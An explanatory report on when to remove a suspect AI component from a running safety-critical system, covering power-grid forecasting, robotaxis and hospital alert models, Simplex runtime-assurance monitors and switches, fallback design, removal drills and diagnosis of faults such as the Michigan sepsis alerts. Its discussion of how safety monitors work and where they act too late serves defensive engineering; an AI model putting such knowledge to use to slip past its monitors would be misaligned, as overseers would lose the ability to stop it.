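# When to remove a suspect AI component from a running safety-critical system

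## AI components in running systems, and what happens when they stop

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as a power grid, a road vehicle or a hospital. All three now contain AI components, which are models trained on data to do one job inside a larger machine or organisation. A model becomes a suspect component when there is evidence that it may be unsafe, and remains one until someone confirms the fault or rules it out. In the meantime, the operator has to decide what to do with it while people still depend on the system. Leaving the model in place may hurt people, but so may removing it, because the fallback that takes over (a simpler controller, an earlier version of the model, or human staff) may do the job worse.

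Much of the experience with this decision comes from aircraft, nuclear plants and conventional software. How far it applies to learned models depends on what the model does and how it fails.

### What the components do

A grid operator has to keep generation equal to consumption at every moment, so much of the AI in electricity supply predicts one or the other. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, lists demand forecasting and deciding which equipment to maintain first among the uses at utilities. In Great Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) forecasts solar output up to 36 hours ahead with a model named Quartz Solar, which uses satellite images and weather data and updates every minute. According to NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain*, the control room uses these forecasts to decide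 how much generation to hold in reserve. On 8 July 2025, solar output peaked at 14,023 megawatts, 40% of the country's supply at that moment. A 10% forecast error would have been about 1,400 megawatts, or 4% of total supply.

Other grid models are used to advise operators. The Dutch grid operator TenneT has a tool, GridOptions, that looks for lines likely to overload within the next 24 hours and proposes several ways to relieve them, with evidence for and against each. The operators make every decision and carry out every action themselves. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI tools of its kind in a control room.

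In a driverless car, software does all the driving. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state that month, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The software is a collection of models. A typical design in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, has eight separate vision components, whose outputs feed further modules that locate the car, plan its path and steer it. One of these parts may be suspect while the car still needs all the others to move.

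Most hospital models affect patients less directly. An image-reading model marks a possible tumour or bleed on a scan, or moves an urgent scan up the queue. A deterioration alert combines pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results to warn staff that a patient on an ordinary ward may be getting worse. In both cases, a clinician normally decides how to act on the output.

### Three kinds of placement

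What matters for removal is what people lose when the component stops, and on that measure the sectors overlap a good deal.

Some components give advice that people can do without. If Quartz Solar stopped tonight, NESO could go back to cruder forecasts and hold more reserve. NESO estimates that the tool saves about £30 million a year, so stopping it would cost on the order of £80,000 a day, with a higher cost in June than in December. A radiologist can read scans without the model's marks, though the queue will grow.

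The claim that a system can do without an AI component needs checking, and it can stop being true. Under NESO's *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025), a consultation draft, older forecasting methods would run alongside new ones for a period so that forecasters can measure the improvement, and would be retired after testing. Retiring them removes the easiest fallback. Staff also lose practice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, lists the loss of manual skills among the risks of putting AI into industrial control. Advice from an AI component is harmless only if people notice when it is bad. All eight of TenneT's users completed a set of test tasks with GridOptions, most of them unaided, but the test contained no case in which the tool offered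 a poor solution.

Other components hold control while a person supervises. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* describes one used on the Swiss transmission grid, which Swissgrid runs. When actual generation or consumption departs from plan, Swissgrid has to buy "control energy" to close the gap. It can use a slower product or a fast automatic one, which it prefers to save for critical moments. A model now makes that choice and activates the energy itself, while human operators keep an overview. If the model stops, the operators take the task back. They did it by hand for decades, so the power supply should continue, but the work is heavy and Swissgrid concedes that people cannot consistently find the cheapest option in real time.

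The Swiss tool also shows that a model's placement depends on how people use it and can change quickly. According to Swissgrid (2026), the tool began as decision support that the control room hardly used, partly because it took too much time, until the company brought in interns to help run it. It became an autopilot between January and May 2025, so a removal plan written in December 2024 would have described it as an optional aid and been out of date by May.

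In the third placement, the component has control and nobody else is ready to take over. A robotaxi has no driver on board, and a controller that continuously adjusted a ventilator with no clinician at the bedside would be in the same position. A handover, in which control passes from the component to its fallback, may have to happen within a few seconds, and there may be no one to hand over to.

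Suppose that one and the same fault appears in all three places: after an update, a model goes wrong whenever there is fog.

- In the solar forecast, the control room can drop the model on the first foggy morning, pay for extra reserve and investigate at leisure. Waiting for proof gains very little.
- In the balancing autopilot, the wrong activations go out automatically, and CISA cautions that problems with AI in direct control can escalate before operators become aware of them. The supervisor should probably take over, but would rather do so with enough colleagues in the room than in the middle of the evening peak.
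- In the robotaxi, switching the model off in fog is the one thing nobody should do while the car is moving. The car has to slow down, find somewhere to stop and stay there, and the faulty model has to get it that far. After that the sensible step may be to keep the fleet off the road in fog and let it drive in clear weather.

### Safe states

A safe state is a condition the system can stay in without unacceptable danger. A fail-safe design brings the system to such a state after a failure, usually by stopping it. Where stopping is itself dangerous, engineers use a fail-operational design, which keeps the system working after a failure.

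A stopped car is usually safe, but not if it has stopped in a live freeway lane or across a railway line. A power grid has no safe stopped state. Generation has to match consumption second by second to hold the frequency steady, at 50 hertz in Europe. Swissgrid treats small deviations as normal, but large or lasting ones put stable operation at risk. Shutting the grid down would end the imbalance, but it would cause the blackout that operators are trying to prevent. A patient on a ventilator cannot go without air while engineers check the software, so someone has to ventilate the patient another way.

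Deciding whether an AI component can be turned off requires finding out two separate things: whether the whole system has a safe state, and whether the component has to keep working until the system reaches it. Quartz Solar forecasts solar output for a grid that can never stop, but the model itself can stop at short notice because something else can do the forecasting tolerably well. A car's vision models have to keep working until the car has stopped, even though it can stop almost anywhere.

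### The five choices

An operator with a suspect component can do one of five things, or several in sequence.

- Keep it and watch it. The component retains its full authority while people, or a monitor (a separate mechanism that checks its inputs, outputs or results), gather more evidence.
- Restrict it. The component stays in service with limits on where, when or with what authority it acts. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after the cars had entered work zones, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, as Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. For a tool like the Swiss autopilot, a restriction could mean going back to recommendations that an operator has to confirm.
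- Roll it back, which means putting an earlier version of the same component in its place. This requires that the earlier version still exists, still fits the system around it, and does not have the same fault.
- Hot swap it: replace it without stopping the system it serves. The replacement may be a repaired model, an earlier version or something of a different design. Rollback is a choice about what goes in and hot swap about how it goes in, so one operation can be both.
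- Remove it, and let the fallback carry on. If the component was advisory, the fallback may be a colleague with a spreadsheet. For a robotaxi fleet it may be no service at all, and Waymo (2026) describes its rides as "a vital service that people have come to rely on".

The component's placement narrows the options considerably. If it gives advice that people can do without, removing it causes little disruption and should be close to automatic once the suspicion is serious. If it controls the system under supervision, all five options remain open, and the hard part is timing the handover. If nobody is ready to take over, the first move is nearly always to keep the component running just long enough to reach a safe state, if there is one. If there is no safe state, the only workable option is a hot swap to a replacement that is already running and ready, which someone must have built beforehand.

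### How a learned model goes wrong

Reliability engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic ones. Hardware fails at random because parts wear out at different times, and the classic remedy is a spare. If two controllers each have a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given month, and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing that month is one in a million.

Two copies of one model do not fail independently. A fault in the model will normally show up in both when they get the same input, so if each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of losing both is also one in a thousand and the spare adds no protection. Engineers describe cases between independent and identical failure with a beta factor, the share β of failures that hit both units at once. If p is the chance that one unit fails, the chance of losing both is roughly βp + ((1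 − β)p)². When p is one in a thousand and β is only 10%, the result is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times worse than for independent units.

A technician can replace a broken sensor with another of the same type, but replacing a suspect model with a fresh copy changes nothing, so the fallback has to differ from the model in some way that matters. A doubt about one copy also applies to all the others. If driving software is suspect, every city that uses it is affected at once, and whatever takes over has to absorb the whole load on the same day. Models of different designs can still share a fault if they use the same inputs. The draft of the strategy that NESO published in March 2026 describes its long reliance on one supplier of weather data as "a critical and single source of error". NESO has begun to add other suppliers.

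Ordinary software has this problem too, since a bug sits in every installed copy. But ordinary software also has a written specification, so an engineer can judge a given output wrong and often trace it to a line of code. The National Academies point out that a learned component's specification is a set of training examples, which is always incomplete because no one can collect data for every possible input. For inputs between the examples, engineers rely on the model to behave smoothly. Sometimes the model has learned something other than what they intended. One system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

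Some errors are therefore normal, unlike in a calculator, and a single error proves little. If a hospital accepted an image-reading model with a rate of one miss per thousand scans, staff should expect two misses in 2,000 scans. They learn almost nothing from finding three, because a model with that miss rate would produce three or more about a third of the time. A fault would show up as a higher miss rate, or as misses that cluster in one kind of patient. Such clustering is common. The National Academies describe it in imaging systems that were trained at a university hospital and then used in hospitals with a different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Conditions that were rare in the training data became frequent, and the error rate rose although nobody had changed the model.

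A model can also lose accuracy without being modified. CISA describes this as drift, which occurs when incoming data diverge from the training data, for example after a change in the production process. Drift complicates rollback. Last month's version of ordinary software is attractive because it worked last month, but if conditions have changed, an earlier model may do worse than the suspect one because it learned from even older data.

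Reproducing the fault is often the slowest part. Developers usually build some randomness into large language models, such as those behind chatbots, so the same input may produce different outputs. Vision and forecasting models are generally more repeatable, but repeating a result requires the exact input, which many operators have not kept. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could reconstruct afterwards which inputs an AI system had used, what actions it took and why.

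A large fleet exposes rare faults but also makes them hard to recognise. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 rides would appear about every two days across Waymo's California service at its September 2026 volume, while a single car giving 20 rides a day would take nearly 14 years to show it once. The operator sees only occasional odd events, in different cars on different streets, each with its own plausible explanation.

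## Preparing for removal before the component goes live

An operator can take its time investigating odd events only if it can remove the model at any moment, which requires preparation before launch. The operator needs a fallback that does not share the model's inputs or flaws, a monitor to raise the alarm, a tested switch, a named person with the authority to use it, a stored earlier version of the model, and a list of everything that uses the model's output. If any of these is missing when suspicion arises, engineers will have to put it in place while the suspect component is still running.

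### What the fallback may share with the model

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes functional redundancy, the usual way to keep a fallback from failing together with the model. Different algorithms or different kinds of sensor cover the same function, so fewer faults affect both the model and the fallback.

They also work out how a hidden connection can undo it. In their example, a car has a learned obstacle detector, fed by a preprocessing step, and a simple backup detector that reads data from a laser scanner (lidar). If the backup has its own path from the sensor, a fault in the preprocessing cannot reach the car's planner, because the backup still detects the obstacle. If engineers instead connect the backup to the same preprocessing step, and both that step and the learned detector are faulty, the chance that the error reaches the planner rises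 from zero to f₁f₃. Here f₁ is the chance that the planner inherits a fault from the learned detector, and f₃ is the chance that the backup inherits one from the preprocessing. With f₁ at 0.8 and f₃ at 0.25, the result is one in five. Bansal and colleagues therefore prohibit the backup from using anything upstream of the model it guards against.

They do let it use the lane markings that the driving network finds, reasoning that lane detection and obstacle detection are independent. An operator should check this for its own system, since one network may compute both from the same internal features.

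Their proof assumes every sensor works, so it does not cover the failure of a shared one. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a small rover whose neural network and fallback both steer using the same lidar. The fallback's side of the computer controls the lidar and processes its data, so a fault or an intruder on the neural network's side cannot corrupt what the fallback receives, but if the lidar broke, both would be unable to see.

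### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the standard way to combine a fallback, a monitor and a switch. According to Nesti and colleagues, engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while it runs. The computer scientist Lui Sha stated its principle in the title of a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha questioned the common belief that software diversity brings robustness, and proposed a backup simple enough for engineers to verify.

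*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast program, too complex to verify, sorts a list. A small verified checker prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items and confirms that the result is in order, while a timer limits how long it may take. If the result is late or wrong, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list instead. The system therefore always sorts correctly, whatever the fast program does.

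Physical control is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a given steering command is the right one. Simplex only checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after the command, which is easier to determine.

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, computes a command.
2. The monitor works out what state the command would lead to.
3. If the simple controller could recover from that state, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one.
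4. If it could not, the switch blocks the command and gives control to the simple controller.
5. The simple controller brings the system well back inside the range from which it can recover. The complex controller may then resume, though for a suspect component the rule should probably require a person's approval.

For this to work, engineers must verify the simple parts thoroughly. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt these parts, that they always run on time, and that the simple controller works correctly under every fault the designers have considered.

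Engineers now call all such designs runtime assurance. The supervised component can even be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

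That system did not have to determine why the pilot had stopped flying. Being able to act without knowing the cause is also useful with learned models, which developers update often and nobody can fully verify. The safety argument rests on the monitor and the backup, so engineers do not have to repeat it for each new version of the model. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers using runtime assurance still need some confidence in the main controller.

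The hard part is defining the states from which the backup can recover. Nesti and colleagues could calculate them for a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. They described the pendulum's state with a vector x, made up of two angles and the speeds at which they change, and computed a matrix P such that the backup, a simple controller, can recover whenever xᵀPx is below 1. The monitor switches to the backup when this value reaches 1 and returns control to the neural network only when the value has fallen below 0.1. Without the gap between the two thresholds, control could switch rapidly back and forth.

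Strictly, the monitor should test the state that the next command will produce, because one bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery. The team tested only the current state because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable range was cautious. This caused no failures in their experiments, but they advise other designers to take this limitation into account.

### How early the monitor has to act

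A failure can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but can no longer avoid doing so. A monitor that waits for a violation therefore acts too late to prevent it.

An invented example shows how to set the threshold. A car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle that its AI has missed. The backup can only brake, at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration: 400 / 10 = 40 metres. If detecting the problem and switching take half a second, the car covers another 10 metres first, so the monitor must act before the gap falls below 50 metres. In general, with speed v, delay t and deceleration a:

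distance needed = vt + v²/(2a)

| Speed | Distance needed, dry road (5 m/s²) | Distance needed, wet road (2.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 25 m |
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 52.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 90 m |
| 30 m/s | 105 m | 195 m |

A fixed threshold of 50 metres would be wrong at almost any other speed. It would stop a car creeping up to a traffic queue and be far too late on a motorway. The monitor has to recalculate the threshold continually and account for the wet road.

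The formula also gives the maximum speed for a given detection distance. Bansal and colleagues use a backup detector that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle only if it is tall enough, and the required height increases with distance. If the backup is guaranteed to detect a low obstacle only within 30 metres, the car in the example must not exceed 15 m/s, however good its AI's perception is. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away. Crossing and oncoming traffic, which make up much of city driving, remain an open problem.

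### What the arrangement costs

A cautious monitor switches away from the AI when it doesn't need to. In a simulation by Bansal and colleagues, the AI failed to detect an obstacle in the neighbouring lane, which the car could have passed safely. An older design treated everything in view as if it were in the car's own lane, so the car braked to a halt. The newer design used lane information, so the car eased off the throttle and finished the route. Across Waymo's roughly 51,000 rides a day in California, a monitor that wrongly stopped one ride in a thousand would strand about 51 cars a day, some of them in live lanes.

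A permissive monitor switches too late. If the one in the worked example acted at 45 metres instead of 50, the car would have 35 metres left for braking and would hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. Nesti and colleagues faced this trade-off with their rover in a corridor two metres wide. Generous safety margins at the sides would have triggered many false stops, so they used smaller ones. They accepted the risk because the network's design limited its speed commands to 1 m/s, a third of the rover's top speed. The choice of margin therefore relied on the design of the network, the component the monitor was there to guard against. When they simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor repeatedly slowed the rover, which still finished without a collision.

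Letting the AI try again can soften the trade-off. In the design by Bansal and colleagues, the safety layer can send the AI's planner the position of the missed obstacle and ask for a new plan, and it brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe. This makes sense for an isolated error, but less sense once the whole model is suspect, because it keeps the model in control for longer.

The fallback also may not do the job the operator bought the AI to do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that the safe controller need only maintain or recover safety, without matching the advanced controller's functions. For the car, that means coming to a full stop. In the simulations by Bansal and colleagues, the car hit an undetected obstacle in its lane in every run when the AI drove without a backup. With the backup, it never hit the obstacle but also never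 completed the route, partly because the test ended once the car had stopped.

A simple fallback limits how the AI can be used even while the AI is working properly. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the older 747. Sha notes that the aircraft should stay within the range the secondary controller can stabilise, even when the normal controller is flying it. Suppose an AI tool lets a control room load a power line to 95% of its limit, while operators working by hand would keep to 85%. If the tool is removed at a busy hour, the operators are left with a line loaded ten percentage points above what they can manage. They can either keep the line at 85% from the start and forgo much of the tool's benefit, or arrange in advance a way to cut the load quickly by ten points.

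The mathematics of Simplex carries over only partly to other sectors. It works best where physics determines what happens next and a simple limit separates safe from unsafe. Some hospital equipment qualifies, such as Sha's example of an infusion pump that gives a patient more morphine at the press of a button and has to be safe however often the patient presses it. An image-reading model has no such limit, since nobody can calculate a recoverable range for a missed tumour. Its monitor will be a statistical check or an attentive colleague, and staff will decide when to switch. Fleets are also difficult, because fifty cars that each stop safely may together block a junction. Distributed versions of Simplex give each machine its own monitor and backup, but *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) cautions that engineers then also have to reason about interactions between the machines.

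### Lists, stored versions and authority

The rest of the preparation is organisational. CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven other agencies cover much of it in the joint guidance they published on 3 December 2025 on AI in operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment).

CISA and ASD's ACSC ask infrastructure operators to have a fail-safe mechanism for any process that uses AI, which reverts the process to traditional automation or manual operation. Operators should set thresholds for going back to the non-AI system, for example when the quality of the AI's outputs drops too far. They should train staff to check the AI against other sensors, to know what to do when its output is invalid, and to keep up their manual skills. Incident plans should cover both attacks on the AI and ordinary failures, and safety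 procedures should include how to bypass or replace the AI.

Some preparations for removal have to go into the contract. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to specify when AI features can be disabled and to keep control over disabling them. They also want vendors to disclose any sign that a product can give improper advice, and they advise operators to ask whether it can run without a continuous connection to the vendor. Without these terms, an operator may discover during an incident that only the vendor can turn the model off.

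The agencies also recommend an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them. It is easy to neglect what relies on them. Suppose a hospital's deterioration alert sends its scores to the ward pagers, and someone later connects the scores to the program that plans night staffing. When the hospital turns the alert off, the pagers stop receiving scores, as staff expect. But the staffing program treats missing scores as zero risk and schedules fewer nurses. The inventory therefore needs to record what each dependent system does when the component's output stops.

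Operators should also record a "known good state" that they can restore from a backup. For a learned model, the backup needs to include the matching preprocessing code, settings and software libraries as well as the trained parameters. It should also include sample inputs with the outputs the model gave at the time, so that engineers can confirm that the restored version behaves as it used to.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses similar issues for AI of every kind in its AI Risk Management Framework. Under MANAGE 2.4, organisations should have mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. NIST's *Manage*, a companion text, suggests regularly reviewing the bypass procedure and the thresholds that trigger it, studying upstream and downstream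 effects, preserving evidence, and setting criteria for putting an updated component back. One situation that may call for deactivation is an impending risk for which nobody can find a feasible remedy in time. This is the closest match to a suspect component because it does not require a confirmed fault.

Who is responsible for removing a component depends on how quickly the decision must be made. In the braking example, there is only half a second to decide, so the designers make the decision in advance when they write the switching rule. Withdrawing the model from a whole fleet or hospital takes minutes or hours and needs a named person in charge. That person needs a deputy for nights and weekends, working login details, and written permission to act on suspicion without first proving a fault.

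All of this guidance is advisory. CISA and ASD's ACSC say every action in their document is voluntary, and NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. Regulators issue binding orders under separate laws. NIST is revising the framework, and in April 2026 Sheh and Stanley announced in *Concept Note* that work had begun on a version for critical infrastructure, which is meant to address graceful degradation and fail-safe operation.

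### Drills

An untested switch may be slower than its designers think. If the switch in the braking example takes one second instead of half a second, the car has only 30 metres left when it starts to brake, and it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. Normal driving would not have revealed the error, because it never uses the switch.

To test the mechanism, engineers have to cause the failure on purpose. Nesti and colleagues pointed their rover at a wall, replaced its normal commands with a constant speed close to its maximum of about 3 m/s, and checked that the monitor stopped it in time. They also threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, which triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond sensor cycle.

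In the pendulum test, the slowest of 10,000 measurements showed the neural network's answer reaching the safe side of the computer in 3.98 milliseconds, just within the limit of 4. But 10,000 control cycles cover only 40 seconds of operation, and a longer run could easily use up the 0.02-millisecond margin. Because the monitor treats a missing answer as a reason to switch, late answers would probably cause needless handovers.

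Drills for staff can follow a similar progression, from cheap and harmless to realistic:

- On a test system, engineers remove the model, start the fallback and load the stored version.
- In shadow running, the fallback works on live inputs while its outputs have no effect, and staff compare its results with the model's.
- In a quiet period, the operator removes the model from the live service for an hour, with everyone forewarned and the model ready to resume.
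- Later it repeats the exercise at a busier time, with the deputy in charge and without warning the shift. This is suitable only where the earlier drills went well and a failed handover would not endanger anyone.

At each stage, someone should time the intervals from alarm to decision, from decision to switch, and from switch to stable service. These intervals correspond to the delay in the braking formula, and people usually cause most of that delay. The live stages can also expose problems that don't show up on a test system, such as an expired password, a cancelled data feed that the fallback needs, a staffing program missing from the list, or a jolt to the system at handover.

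A few successful drills prove little about reliability. If a switch fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 20 successful drills, an operator can be 95% confident only that the switch fails less than about one time in seven. Showing a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 successes in a row. No hospital will hold 299 drills, so engineers should automate the tests of the mechanical part and save staff time for the part that involves judgement. Software companies have gone further by causing failures in live systems. The reading list in NIST's text includes Chaos Monkey, a Netflix program that shuts down the company's own servers at random to check that the service survives. A video service can tolerate an outage from such a test, but power grid operators would need to run it on a simulator.

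Drill results also go out of date. A drill from March is little guide to a model that engineers updated in June, or to a fallback whose only experienced user has since left. The operator should repeat the relevant part of the drill after every change to the model, the fallback or the systems that use the model's output. If a drill fails, the operator should treat removal as unavailable until engineers have fixed the problem and a repeat drill has succeeded.

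## Finding out whether the component is at fault

Suppose a hospital has a model that marks possible brain bleeds on scans, and it has marked twice as many this month as last month. The count alone can't show whether the model is faulty or is working normally while something around it has changed. A scanner may be badly calibrated, more patients may actually have bleeds, or a clinic may have begun sending a kind of scan the model's developers never tested.

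Removing the model fixes the problem only if the model is at fault. If a hospital's scanner is faulty, the radiologists who take over from the model will read the same poor images. Removal may still limit the harm, since a sound model can also injure people when its data is bad, and an operator may have to act before anyone has confirmed the cause. But if the hospital stops looking for the cause once the model is removed, the scanner will stay faulty and the hospital will also have lost a working model.

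*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, names drift as a major cause of malfunctions in AI systems. Drift, which the letter calls dataset shift, can come from new technology, new patients or settings, or new behaviour.

| Cause | Main test | Result that points to it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
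| Faulty model | Replay stored inputs; run the earlier version alongside | Errors on accurate, familiar inputs, or errors that only the newer version makes | Remove, roll back or retrain |
| Faulty input data | Check the sensor against an independent one | Errors disappear once engineers correct the inputs | Mend the sensor or data feed |
| Changed environment | Compare sites | Accurate inputs, with errors rising wherever conditions have changed | Retrain, or restrict to familiar conditions |
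| Changed use | Compare sites and groups of users | Errors concentrated where people use the model in a new way | Change the practice, or limit who may use the model |

### Running the tests

Replaying stored inputs is usually the quickest test. Engineers first replay sample inputs they saved when the model was known to be good. If the outputs no longer match the original ones, something in the component has changed, perhaps a setting or a preprocessing step. If they match, the model could still have a fault that was there from the start. The engineers then replay the cases that raised the suspicion, and an expert checks both the inputs and the outputs.

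A replay can miss a fault if the test set leaves out the cases that would expose it. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) studied BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. Among patients within eight hours of circulatory failure, the model's average risk estimate was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors order tests when they are worried, and the model had apparently learned to associate an older test with lower risk. Its developers had anticipated this bias but found only a minor effect because they had excluded time points with missing measurements, and replaying the same test set would have given the same result.

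The operator also needs to have kept the inputs. Noori and colleagues propose a logging protocol, MedLog, that records the model version, inputs and output each time a model runs, and adds the outcome once it is known. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a feasibility study of a monitoring service for chest X-ray models. The service kept raw monitoring data for 30 days. The researchers extracted the second site's data after that period, so they could not reanalyse that site's inputs or the models' outputs.

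Comparing versions shows whether an update introduced the fault. Engineers run the current and earlier versions on the same recent inputs, with the earlier one in shadow. If the two disagree on 60 of 5,000 scans, any errors the update introduced must be among those 60, which a radiologist can review in an afternoon. The comparison doesn't reveal errors that both versions make, whether they come from a bad scanner or an inherited flaw.

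When a vendor hosts the model, the hospital may not know that the version has changed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical models degrade, describes a test in which researchers asked GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that variation may be ordinary randomness, so engineers should also repeat the questions on the same day to measure how much the answers vary without an update.

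To check a sensor, engineers compare it with an independent instrument, correct the data and rerun the model. Clalit Health Services in Israel did roughly this with a model that predicts hospital admissions. Noori and colleagues report that Clalit's laboratories switched to a new kit for one blood test in March 2023, and the monitoring system flagged the altered values in the middle of that year. Staff then ran the model with and without a correction. After 18 months of drift, only about 1% of patients had a risk score that was off by more than one percentage point, so there was little reason to remove the model.

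A model can lose accuracy even when nothing is physically wrong with the instruments. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly lost accuracy because the hospital's new record software stored the same measurements in a slightly different form. Researchers fixed the problem by changing how the data entered the model.

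Comparing sites helps to separate a local cause from a general one. If the component goes wrong at every hospital with the same version on the day of an update, the update is the most likely cause. If it goes wrong at only one hospital, engineers should look for a cause in that hospital's scanners, patients or staff. If it goes wrong at several hospitals on different dates, each following a local outbreak, the environment has probably changed. This comparison requires monitoring each site separately. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a monitor for each hospital and a central system that combines their signals. So far its evidence comes from a simulation with real imaging data.

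A changed use can be the hardest to notice, because checks of the model and the data feed find nothing wrong. In their supplement, Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a commercial melanoma-detection model whose specificity (the share of harmless moles it correctly clears) differed by up to 40% depending on whether the skin had been marked with a surgical pen. Dermatologists and family doctors mark skin at different rates, so the model could appear to fail when a hospital has merely offered it to a new department. Comparing errors by department would reveal this even if the hospital-wide average hid it.

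### The sepsis alerts at Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals use warning models to find it early. The University of Michigan's hospital used one from Epic Systems, a medical records software company. In April 2020, the hospital switched the alerts off, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

According to Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chairs the hospital committee that decided on the pause, the pandemic had produced spurious alerts by changing the patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, add that the pause followed nurses' complaints about too many alerts.

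The same study compared alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems during the three weeks before and the three weeks after each system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. An increase on this scale makes a fault confined to Michigan unlikely.

The higher share of patients triggering alerts doesn't prove that the alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share from 9% to only about 14%. The other 400 or so alerts a day came from patients who were sicker than before, from mistakes by the model, or from both. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their data cannot separate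 these causes. They point out that even accurate alerts might have been unhelpful, because hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis.

Later work showed that the model had problems of its own. A Michigan study of nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and often raised false alarms, as DHInsights reported in *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. Those stays took place before the pandemic, so the pandemic cannot explain the misses. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. Like BEACON, the model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors were already worried.

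So the environment had changed and the model was also weak. Switching the alerts off was a reasonable response to either problem, so the committee could act before it knew which was to blame. The cause would have mattered when deciding whether to turn them back on. A hospital that blamed only the pandemic and restored the alerts after the wave passed would have been using a model that missed two out of three cases.

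### Why the evidence arrives late

Noori and colleagues note that many outcomes follow days, months or years after the model's output, and that the data may be in someone else's records. A hospital may learn that a model missed a tumour only when the patient comes back a year later, and the patient may go to a different hospital instead. A grid operator, by contrast, learns within hours how good a solar forecast was.

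Staff also change the outcome by acting on the prediction. Suppose a deterioration alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would get worse without help. If early treatment saves half of those 40, 20 alerts appear correct in the records and 80 appear false. If the staff become faster and save 30, 10 alerts appear correct. The apparent hit rate falls from 20% to 10% because the ward improved, even though the model hasn't changed.

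A prediction can change the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performativity. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts unplanned readmissions. When clinicians trust the model, patients with high scores get more follow-up care, which can prevent the predicted readmissions.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* why a simple error count misleads when it includes only patients who received no extra treatment. Those patients mostly have low scores, and the mix of patients shifts as staff come to trust the model more or less. The group's overall error rate can therefore change even if the model stays the same.

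Their solution is to compare patients with the same score, checking, for example, whether about 10% of untreated patients whom the model gave a 10% risk still get worse. The comparison works if staff choose whom to treat based on the score and other recorded facts. It also works if they use unrecorded facts, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time. Neither condition is safe to assume in an emergency, when staff are changing how they treat everyone.

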